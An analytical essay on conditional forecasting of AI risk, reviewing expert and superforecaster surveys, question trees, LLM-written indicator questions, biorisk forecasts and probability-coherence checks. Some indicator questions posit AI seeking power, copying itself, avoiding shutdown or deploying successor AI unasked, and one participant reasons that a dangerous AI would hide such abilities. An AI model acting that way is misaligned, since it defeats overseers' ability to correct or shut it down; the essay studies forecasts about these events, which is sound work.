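The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk averaged 0.25%, and the experts' averaged 16.8%. The table shows how answers to some of the indicator questions would change those estimates. "Risk if yes" is the average of each person's ratio, $P(U \mid c)/P(U)$, so 2 means a typical estimate would double.

| Indicator question | Date | Superforecasters: risk if yes | Superforecasters: uncertainty resolved | Experts: risk if yes | Experts: uncertainty resolved |
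|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively | 2050 | × 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | × 13.4 | 3.55% | × 1.9 | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | × 2.5 | 1.68% | × 1.2 | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power | 2050 | × 2.4 | 1.59% | × 1.4 | 3.00% |
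| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 2030 | × 1.9 | 1.37% | × 0.8 | 0.18% |
| High AI investment, poor signs on safety | 2070 | × 1.3 | 0.54% | × 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | × 0.8 | 0.37% | × 1.5 | 14.71% |
| AI passes a strict Turing test (from Metaculus) | 2030 | × 1.1 | 0.27% | × 0.8 | 0.15% |
| AI buys goods and services by itself | 2030 | × 1.0 | 0.02% | × 1.6 | 0.98% |

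For the superforecasters, interview questions with answers due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular platform questions with similar dates (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .10). But the average 2030 interview question would resolve only 1.2% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, and even the most informative question for any date would resolve just over 6%.

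Administrative disempowerment ranked first among the 2030 questions for both groups, but the superforecasters' score depends almost entirely on one person. This respondent gave extinction a 0.1% chance and disempowerment a 0.5% chance, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if disempowerment happened. Those answers score 25% of the maximum under the VOI formula. The other seven superforecasters must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum, which would rank the question around fifth of the eight 2030 questions. On average, they would also hardly change their extinction estimates if disempowerment happened, so the group's multiplier of 13.4 doesn't represent anyone in it. One strong opinion also raised the score of the top question overall, on AI killing a million people.

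McCaslin and colleagues defend using averages by arguing that an outlier in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is possible, but eight people are too few to tell whether the faction exists. Still, the interview questions' advantage over platform questions doesn't depend on this one person. The six interview questions for 2030 other than the disempowerment question average about 0.8%, which is six or seven times the platform questions' average.

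A bigger problem is how the researchers chose the questions they compared. Most of the interview questions had passed a filter that favored informative ones, and some of the scores in that filter came from the same eight people. The platform questions were chosen for their popularity. Users of these sites forecast whatever interests them, such as whether AI will make a good film, and nobody had asked them to look for signs of extinction. The result therefore shows that people who try to write informative questions about extinction can do better than people who aren't trying, but not that the hour-long interviews were necessary. The researchers did not compare the interviews with a simpler method that had the same aim, such as asking the superforecasters to write questions themselves.

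The experts and superforecasters found different questions informative. The experts' highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070, meaning a general AI that performs well on tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend and that safety researchers trust. The superforecasters would become slightly less worried if no aligned AGI existed by then, perhaps because they took it to mean that nobody had built AGI at all. In general, the superforecasters learned more from concrete harms and the experts more from evidence about alignment. But all the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were skeptical, so the difference may come from their views on the risk, their training or something else.

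For the experts, questions about 2050 and 2070 resolved 5.9% of the uncertainty on average, compared with 0.63% for questions about 2030 (p = .043). The experts evidently don't expect to learn much by 2030 that would change their minds. The superforecasters' averages for the two periods were almost the same.

When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the study, a reader asked why a warning shot like administrative disempowerment should nearly double the experts' estimate of the risk. Such an event would be a sign that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that very few experts had answered the question, and that those who had might expect society to respond badly to this kind of event. In the institute's separate debate project, a question about AI killing many people or causing great damage had lowered the concerned group's estimate.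 A small change in the warning shot may therefore reverse its effect on the forecast.

### How stable are the ratings?

The same superforecasters answered most of the questions twice, first with snap judgments and then more carefully about two months later, which gives a rough idea of how consistent they are. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a person's quick and careful VOI scores was only 0.03. Everyone gave the question on deep-learning revenue a VOI of zero in the quick round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the careful round. The person who gave the disempowerment question the 25% score had given it 1.8% two months earlier. Their score for the question on pathogens fell from 43% to 1.2%, although its wording had changed between rounds.

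The later questions have a much higher correlation, 0.99, but most of that agreement seems to come from a single outlier who rated the question on AI killing a million people very highly both times. For most of the other later questions, the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.4. The top-scoring question had failed the filter, and the researchers added it back for the later survey. The filter ranked questions by the superforecasters' median, which one outlier barely affects, whereas the final results use the mean.

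The colleagues who stood in for the experts did even worse on the 2030 questions, where their ratings were negatively correlated with the real experts' ratings. The experts ranked the question about AI making purchases on its own second of seven, although it had been drawn at random from the bottom half. Some of the 64 questions the filter removed were probably better than some it kept.

There were too few respondents for even the careful ratings to rank the questions reliably. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two questions in the main survey differed significantly in either group. The ranking therefore only provides candidate questions that a larger study could test.

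A larger study would take a lot of time and labor. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and needed 24 interviews and a team of eight question writers. At 20 minutes a question, the main survey alone took each superforecaster more than four hours. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterward. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each, and suggest that language models or paid crowds could do some of the writing and filtering.

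### Why a full tree needs sixteen forecasts

Scoring each question separately is not enough to build a tree, because the events may be related. An AI that has killed a million people has probably also sought power, so anyone who already knows about the deaths learns less from hearing about the power-seeking.

Multiplying the table's scores for separate questions can give an impossible probability. Suppose that disempowerment, feasible pathogens, a million deaths and power-seeking all happen. The product of the superforecasters' four ratios (13.4 × 1.9 × 23.2 × 2.4) is about 1,400, which would raise their starting estimate of 0.25% to about 350%. Outliers inflate some of these ratios, but even without outliers, single-question ratings contain no information about how the events are related.

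McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes-or-no answers to these four questions. Seven of the eight took part. They gave each combination a probability, with the 16 adding up to 100%, and estimated the probability of extinction in each. The experts were not asked to do this, so the published diagram of their views shows three separate questions side by side rather than a tree.

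The superforecasters' combined estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that value if none did. A simplified version of the tree uses only the pathogens and the million deaths. The group gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen, and put the risk of extinction at 6.2% if they did. If neither happened, the estimated risk would be about half its starting value.

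That starting estimate had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, the average risk implied by the 16 answers, mainly because one person had gone from 1% to 4.2%. Another had gone from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the other five had not changed their minds. The change may have come from news about AI in the more than six months since the main survey, or from thinking through 16 scenarios. One person's revision moved the group's estimate by more than most of the indicator questions would.

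The number of combinations of answers doubles with every added question, so a tree with ten indicator questions would need 1,024 pairs of forecasts from each person. Trees therefore have to stay small, so the choice of questions matters a lot.

### Do people divide the problem the same way?

Even a well-chosen set of questions may misrepresent how a person thinks. Hickman, who also co-wrote the trees study, makes this objection with Agrawal in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*. They argue that people who disagree often use different "primitives", the basic concepts from which they build their picture of a subject.

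In their example, one forecaster, Arjun, has a single concept of institutional competence, while another, Bernice, thinks separately about how well governments would handle two different crises. Suppose a question about each crisis would, by itself, resolve 10% of the uncertainty for each forecaster. Once Arjun knew how the first crisis went, he would learn almost nothing from the second, so the two questions together would still resolve about 10% for him. For Bernice, they might resolve 20%. Each question's individual value of information (VOI) score would be the same for both forecasters, so a researcher who saw only those scores would conclude that the two reason alike.

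Asking about combinations, as the trees study did with the superforecasters, would reveal this difference, but it would not help if the question that matters most to Bernice isn't in the tree. The researchers chose the four questions in the superforecasters' tree mainly for their high average scores, and every question in the survey had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it. The shared tree may therefore not match anyone's actual reasoning. Hickman and Agrawal suggest that two people each build their own tree and then forecast on the other's. They can then see whether they disagree about how likely an event is, how much it matters, or which events belong in the tree.

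The objection seems right about trees as descriptions of what people think, and the interviews in the original study did produce a separate tree for each expert. But other uses still require a shared list of questions. A government watching for early signs of danger can monitor only so many things, and may prefer questions that are fairly informative to many people over those that are ideal for one.

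### The trees on Metaculus

In August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute put some of the questions online so that anyone could answer them. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) consists of the ultimate question, four of the most informative indicator questions, and a conditional pair on extinction for each of the four.

These questions have drawn few forecasters. lbiii (2024) posted the ultimate question for the institute as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. By October 2025, it had 76 forecasters and a community forecast of 2%, which is above the superforecasters' figure and far below the experts'. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16 forecasters and a community forecast of 7.9%, while one of the popular Metaculus questions in the study had attracted 424 forecasters. These numbers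 are consistent with McCaslin and colleagues' worry that long, technical questions would be less fun to answer.

One of the questions also changed when it was posted on Metaculus. In the study, the superforecasters gave about a 6% chance that AI would kill over a million people *and* the world would respond ineffectively. The Metaculus question is whether the response will be insufficient *if* AI kills that many. Its forecast of 80% therefore doesn't measure how likely the deaths are.

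### Language models as question writers

Language models could do much of the work of building question trees. Hickman and Agrawal tried this at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half the participants wrote indicator questions for a difficult ultimate question, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged the questions by making forecasts, without knowing that some came from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task. The model's questions scored higher on average, but the test was very small and the human writers had only a short time.

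*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), which has several authors from the Forecasting Research Institute, is a much larger study. The researchers gave eight language models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with recent news articles about each. Each model then wrote one indicator question per market question, to be settled within a given 30-day window. A separate model later determined whether and when the indicator event had happened. The score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the market's average prices in the 24 hours before and the 24 hours after the event.

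The trees study relied on people's predictions of how their own beliefs would change, whereas Dai and colleagues use changes that actually occurred in market prices. However, researchers can observe the price change only for the answer that came true, and other news on the same day can also move the price. Dai and colleagues therefore report only averages over many questions, and compare them with what a randomly chosen moment in the window would have scored.

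The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for random timing. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. The largest price change in each window averaged 0.129 bits, but no forecaster could reach that without hindsight, because some of those changes came from surprises or noise. More capable models wrote better questions (the correlation with a general index of capability was 0.90). Later models would probably do better still, but the design excludes the newest ones because the events have to come after a model's training.

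Small differences in wording had a large effect on how informative a question was. For a market on whether loot from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question on whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one on whether a suspect would be arrested *and* charged. The first question scored 0.135 bits because the arrests moved the market. The second scored 0.002 bits because traders had already reacted by the time of the charges four days later. The people who turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions made many such choices, and the study scored only their final versions.

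Other systems have the model supply the probabilities as well as the questions. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes one that starts from a base rate, picks out the relevant factors, and multiplies the odds by a number it assigns to each. Anyone can check each step, but the multiplication is valid only if the factors are independent given the outcome, the same difficulty that made the 16 combinations necessary. *ANCHOR* (2026) tries to address this by having a model build a network with hidden common causes that link related factors. In *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026), language models answer survey questions to fill in a network's probability tables, which normally takes experts many hours. None of the three papers is about the risks of AI, and a model's answers to such a survey would be predictions of what experts believe,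 which may be wrong.

Models may also be unable to identify what their own forecasts depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the factual questions that their forecasts of an event would depend on. They then had the models forecast the same event many times and looked for the questions on which those forecasts disagreed. For 59 college basketball games, they grouped questions from both sets by meaning, and only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both sets. When they randomly shuffled which set each question was assigned to, 39.2% did. The result was similar for 15 events on Metaculus, with 39.9% before shuffling and 70.9% after.

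The models were mostly small, and the method counts every question equally, so a model might still have named the few questions that matter most. But the finding is also relevant to the interviews, because the experts in the trees study had to say in advance what would change their minds, and nobody has yet checked whether people do this better than the models did.

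## What risks do forecasters expect if a milestone is reached?

People's predictions about what would change their minds about a danger are usually hard to check, because the imagined event hasn't happened. The 2025 biosecurity study is an exception, because OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists on the study's troubleshooting test three months before the study appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises the forecasts.

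### An epidemic in 2028

In the study, 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert's unconditional forecast was 0.3%.

The forecasters then considered 13 capabilities that language models might have by early 2026. One was matching the best of five teams on the virology test. Assuming a model did so, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, five times the unconditional estimate. The experts' estimates rose by a similar amount for some of the other capabilities, and superforecasters gave similar answers.

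The median respondent had not expected o3's result until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thought models had probably also reached another of the 13 capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

Taken at face value, the experts' answers now imply a risk of 1.5%, about five times their unconditional forecast of 0.3%. Someone who gave both median figures could have put at most a 20% chance on the test result, since 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%, and should have moved to 1.5% once the result was in. But assuming such an early date also implies fast progress in AI generally. Respondents may have raised their risk estimates partly for that reason, and one test passed early is weaker evidence of such progress.

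A later survey suggests that forecasts did not rise as the conditional answers implied. After publishing the o3 result, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in connection with the laboratory-skills trial. Their median forecast of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is imperfect because the samples were different and some respondents may not have known about the test, but a fivefold increase should still have raised the median somewhat.

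In the trial, only 5% of novices with access to language models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 7% of those with just the internet. The median respondent had predicted 27% and 12%. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey after the trial, the median risk forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 did not change their forecast and nine raised it. Respondents said the risk would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found 25% success with models and 5% without, but they expected only 7% success with models. A high test score seems to have been a poor indicator of how much a model would help novices in practice, at least for the models of mid-2025.

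Experts in the 2025 study also estimated the effect of safeguards, but in a different scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that scenario, and at 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) and the law required gene-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The study's summary gives no estimate with safeguards for the scenario in which a model matches the virologists.

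Oddly, the 1.25% is lower than the 1.5%, although half of all non-experts being able to make a virus is much more alarming than a test score. The difference may mean nothing, because medians from 46 people are noisy. Many respondents may also answer any bad news about AI and biology with a little over 1%. In that case, the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

### Two groups and two months of argument

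The institute's other large study of harm, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), was about the end of humanity. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had given a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster had given 0.38%, and neither group had persuaded the other. Some critics thought the superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments. The study tested this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

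The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The researchers picked both groups for their opposing views, so the gap between them is a poor measure of how far experts in general disagree.

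Participants argued on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas for indicator questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour on each of four more.

The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year for a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

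Even that small convergence came mostly from outside the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to react. Concerned participants had often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, so some of them seem to have been wrong about what would change their minds.

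Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The precise definition of catastrophe explains only some of it. The two sides' medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

### How much would an answer close the gap?

Value of information (VOI) concerns only one person's forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues used a related measure, value of discrimination (VOD), to find out whether an answer would bring two people's forecasts closer together. VOD compares how much the two disagree now with how much they can expect to disagree once they know the answer.

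Let $a$ and $b$ be the two people's probabilities of the ultimate outcome. Their disagreement is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, which simplifies to

$$J(a,b) = (a-b)\,\log\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}$$

This is zero if they agree, and it grows with the difference between their probabilities and the ratio of their odds. They may also disagree about how likely the indicator event $c$ is. If they give it probabilities $r_A$ and $r_B$, the measure uses a compromise, $r$, whose odds are the geometric mean of theirs:

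$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \sqrt{\frac{r_A}{1-r_A}\cdot\frac{r_B}{1-r_B}}$$

VOD is the present disagreement minus the expected later one:

$$\text{VOD} = J(a,b) - \big[\,r\,J(a_c,b_c) + (1-r)\,J(a_{\neg c},b_{\neg c})\,\big]$$

where $a_c$ is the first person's forecast if the event happens and $a_{\neg c}$ their forecast if it doesn't. Dividing by $J(a,b)$ gives the share of the disagreement that the answer would remove on average, and a negative share means the answer would drive the two further apart. If two people agree about the risk with the event and without it, and differ only on how likely the event is, the share is 100%. So if the skeptics and the concerned disagreed only about whether some AI capability would exist by 2030, a question about that capability would close the whole gap.

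The best question they found fell far short of that. It was whether METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Counting both the quick and the careful version, this was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The next best question ranked first for seven pairs.

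The pair with the median score were a skeptic, whom the researchers call Blake, and a concerned participant, Yael.

| | Chance of the METR finding | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in risk | | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability is 22%, and the answer would remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues put this at 1.2 of the 22.7 points, apparently by applying the 5.35% to the gap. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives about 1.0 points.

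The answer most likely to worry the skeptics would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap would narrow only if METR found nothing, which would make Yael slightly less worried.

Even the expected one-point convergence depends on the compromise probability. People with coherent forecasts can't expect them to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they should change them now. So if Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is right, it shrinks by about 1.8 points. The forecasts are therefore expected to converge only if Yael overestimates the chance that AI will soon show these abilities.

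The same question would remove much more of the disagreement between some pairs, such as 23% for a skeptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley. Participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Ume, a concerned participant, would lower their forecast from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to do these things would hide them, so an AI that openly showed them would probably be safe.

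### What would change each group's mind?

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event (by 2030 unless stated) | Concerned: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Skeptics: chance | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 25% | 16% | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
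| METR finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Computing needed for a top result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 32% | 23.1% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software, unasked | 10% | 30% | 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
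| Median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| World economy grows over 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43% | 26% | 19.8% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The first four rows are capability milestones with a date. If any one of them were reached, the concerned group's median forecast would be between 25% and 32%, and the skeptical group's would be between 0.12% and 1%. The groups often disagreed about whether a milestone would be reached, but even if one were, the concerned group's median would still be at least 25 times the skeptical group's.

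Part of the reason is that the skeptics' low starting probabilities limit how much they can expect to learn from any question. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will soon raise that estimate to 1%.

For both groups, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people they already trust would change their minds. The skeptics would follow other superforecasters, and the concerned would follow alignment researchers. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the alignment researcher question said it would make no difference to them. That question was also the most divisive, and would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%. The researchers probably won't halve their estimates, which would leave the concerned more worried and the skeptics' views unchanged. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants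 treated a change of mind as a sign that something convincing had happened.

The skeptics would mostly raise their forecasts if AI caused harm or gained the means to do so. Their median forecast would rise to 1% if AI swung an election by its own choice, and to 0.75% if there were progress towards technology that could kill everyone. The concerned group cared more about whether anyone could make AI safe. Their median forecast would fall to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem agreed that a theoretical solution should work. The median member of each group wouldn't change their forecast if US growth averaged 4% or more until 2030, or if a law required developers to test AI systems before release.

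Some of these forecasts might change with more thought. Participants twice considered a nearly identical question about whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median risk forecast if this happened was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, lower than the group's unconditional forecast. The group had only eleven people, and their later answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so the median could easily shift. Still, the disasters first raised the group's median forecast and later lowered it, which suggests that some of the ten-minute forecasts were little more than first reactions.

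### Would very fast growth be a bad sign?

None of the 37 questions asked how large the risk would be if AGI arrived by a given year. The closest question was whether world output would rise more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. Both groups saw such growth as a sign of very powerful AI. The concerned group put its probability between 15% and 75%, and the skeptics put it between 0.1% and 11.2%.

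Participants disagreed about how the growth would change their estimate of the risk. Ten of the 22 would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecast. Both groups were split. Vincent, who was concerned, would put the risk at 60% if the growth happened and 14% if it didn't, reasoning that AI useful enough to transform the economy has a lot in common with AI that could destroy it. Stella, also concerned, would put it at 1% with the growth and 20% without. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she would take the growth as proof that people had learned to control powerful systems.

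The concerned group's medians, 26% with the growth and 20% without, don't show this. A reader who saw only those two figures would conclude that fast growth is a mildly bad sign, which neither Vincent nor Stella thinks. It also follows that a survey of economists' growth forecasts, however good, isn't enough to establish how dangerous the fast-growth scenario would be.

### Do the groups disagree about when, or about what?

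At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in the typical country's self-reported life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 (it was 5.7 in 2020–22). The groups' answers were much closer on this question.

| Median forecasts | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in points | Ratio |
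|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (end of project) | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| Any of the bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

The two groups seem to expect similar trouble at different times. The concerned group gives a 35% chance of such trouble before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% in the rest of the millennium. The skeptics give 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods.

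Both the period and the outcome change between the first row and the last, and the middle row separates their effects. Widening the outcome, with the date still at 2100, cuts the ratio from 167 to under 5. The longer period then cuts it to 1.3, which is less than a third of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the wider outcome increases the gap, so the longer period accounts for all of the narrowing.

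The two groups also worried about different things. Before 2100, the concerned group's medians add up to 15.5% for the three kinds of AI-caused extinction and 3% for very low well-being, while the skeptics' add up to about 0.06% and 6.5%. The survey had no question about extinction alone after 2100, so a skeptic's 30% may refer to a surveillance state in 2300, and a concerned participant's 40% to extinction in 2050. Their agreement about the millennium is therefore weak evidence that the skeptics expect the same catastrophe later.

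The groups also roughly agree on how likely powerful AI is this century. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. Nobody asked the forecasters for the risk of catastrophe given something like AGI by a date, but these figures allow a rough estimate. If AI can cause a catastrophe only once it is powerful in this sense, dividing each group's final catastrophe forecast by its probability of powerful AI gives about 23% for the concerned and 0.13% for the skeptics, which leaves the gap between them almost unchanged.

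The skeptics might expect powerful AI in the 2090s and the concerned in the 2030s, in which case the skeptics' timeline would leave much less time for a catastrophe before 2100. Forecasters weren't asked when they expected powerful AI, but they were asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". If most skeptics expect powerful AI by 2100, they must also expect it to take a very long time to become dominant, if it ever does.

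Their reasons were mostly about what happens after the milestone. Some important tasks might still need people, robots might lag far behind software, and powerful AI might not be widely used. The median skeptic gave that last possibility a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%. Concerned participants expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that far more capable systems would soon follow. They also thought such systems would likely develop goals that would lead to human extinction. The skeptics saw no strong reason to expect those goals over any others, and forecasting over a longer period wouldn't settle this disagreement.

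## Do conditional and unconditional answers agree?

Dividing a group's forecast of catastrophe by its forecast of powerful AI gives a sensible answer only if the two forecasts are consistent, and often they aren't. A forecaster might raise one number after reading a vivid scenario and forget to raise the others, or might mistype. Answers can be coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability, and still be wrong. But if they contradict each other, the forecaster would change at least one of them on reflection.

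### Three probabilities that can't all be right

Suppose Nadia gives AGI by 2040 a 60% chance, gives catastrophe a 20% chance if that happens, and gives catastrophe a 5% chance overall. The futures with AGI by 2040 already contribute 0.6 × 20 = 12 percentage points of risk, which is more than her total. The formula that fixes a forecaster's risk if the event does not happen then gives

$$P(U \mid \neg c) = \frac{0.05 - 0.6 \times 0.2}{1 - 0.6} = -17.5\%$$

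and no belief about the remaining futures can rescue her. In general, three answers are coherent only if

$$P(c)\,P(U \mid c) \;\le\; P(U) \;\le\; P(c)\,P(U \mid c) + 1 - P(c)$$

Below the lower limit, the implied risk without the event is negative, and above the upper limit it is more than 100%.

A bookmaker could profit from Nadia's mistake. By her own odds, she should be willing to sell for 5 cents a ticket that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe. She should also be willing to buy two tickets. One costs 20 cents and pays $1 if there is a catastrophe, but is refunded if AGI doesn't arrive by 2040. The other costs 12 cents and pays 20 cents if AGI does arrive by then. If AGI arrives by 2040, she loses 7 cents with or without a catastrophe. If it doesn't, she loses 7 cents, or $1.07 if there is a catastrophe. The 7 cents she is sure to lose on a $1 ticket matches the gap between 12% and 5%.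 Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

The test is weak when the condition is improbable. If Nadia gave AGI by 2040 only a 2% chance, she could put the risk given AGI anywhere from 0% to 100% without contradicting her overall 5%. So the test can't detect mistakes about the milestones that people find hardest to imagine. Also asking for the risk if the milestone isn't reached makes the test much stricter, because the overall forecast must then equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition.

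### Do the economists' forecasts add up?

For quantities such as growth, the test is whether the unconditional forecast is close to the weighted average of the scenario forecasts. On average, the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, and their median forecasts of annual growth in the five years to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted average is

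$$0.386 \times 2.0 + 0.474 \times 2.6 + 0.140 \times 3.3 \approx 2.47\%$$

The median economist's unconditional forecast was 2.5%.

This explains how economists can give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress and still expect growth close to the recent 2.4%. Compared with certain slow progress, the chance of moderate progress adds about 0.28 points to expected growth, and the chance of rapid progress adds about 0.18. Even an economist certain of moderate progress would expect growth of only 2.6%. These economists may underrate AI's effect on growth, but their forecasts of AI progress and growth are consistent with each other.

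The same calculation works less well for some other outcomes, such as labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Economists' median forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.47% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.59% | 2.5% |
| Labor productivity growth, 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.41% | 2.0% |
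| Labor force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 5.0% |

Across nine of the survey's outcomes and both dates, the unconditional median is closer to the slow-scenario forecast than the weighted average is in 14 of 18 cases, and the differences in the other four are small. Economists may forget about faster AI when nobody asks them to assume it. Even if they don't, the pattern could also arise because a small chance of a very different world moves a mean more than a median. Tom, the invented forecaster who gives a 10% chance to 12% growth and otherwise expects 2%, has a mean of 3%, but his median is only a little above 2%.

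Group medians can match closely even if no individual's forecasts are coherent. Suppose three people each think slow and fast progress are equally likely.

| Growth forecast | If slow | If fast | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Second person | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Third person | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Group median | 2% | 4% | 3% |

The medians are perfectly consistent, but every person's unconditional forecast lies outside the range of their own conditional forecasts. Averages can mislead in the same way. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the average probabilities in their diagram of the experts' views don't reproduce the reported question scores, because they calculated the scores person by person. Coherence therefore has to be tested for each person as well as in aggregate.

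### The 2026 survey's seven checks

Karger and colleagues did test individuals, using each person's median forecasts.

| What the check flags | Could a careful forecaster fail it? |
|---|---|
| Unconditional forecast far from the weighted average | Yes, if their mean and median differ |
| Unconditional forecast outside the range of the three conditional ones | No, if the scenarios cover every future |
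| Moderate scenario's forecast not between the other two | Yes |
| Effect of AI in the opposite direction to more than 85% of respondents' | Yes |
| Effect of AI in different directions in 2030 and 2050 | Yes, for example if AI disrupts the economy before helping it |
| Forecast outside set limits, such as growth below −2% or above 30% | Yes, if they expect an extreme outcome |
| Unemployment and three job sectors adding up to more than 100% | Yes, slightly, because medians of parts need not add up |

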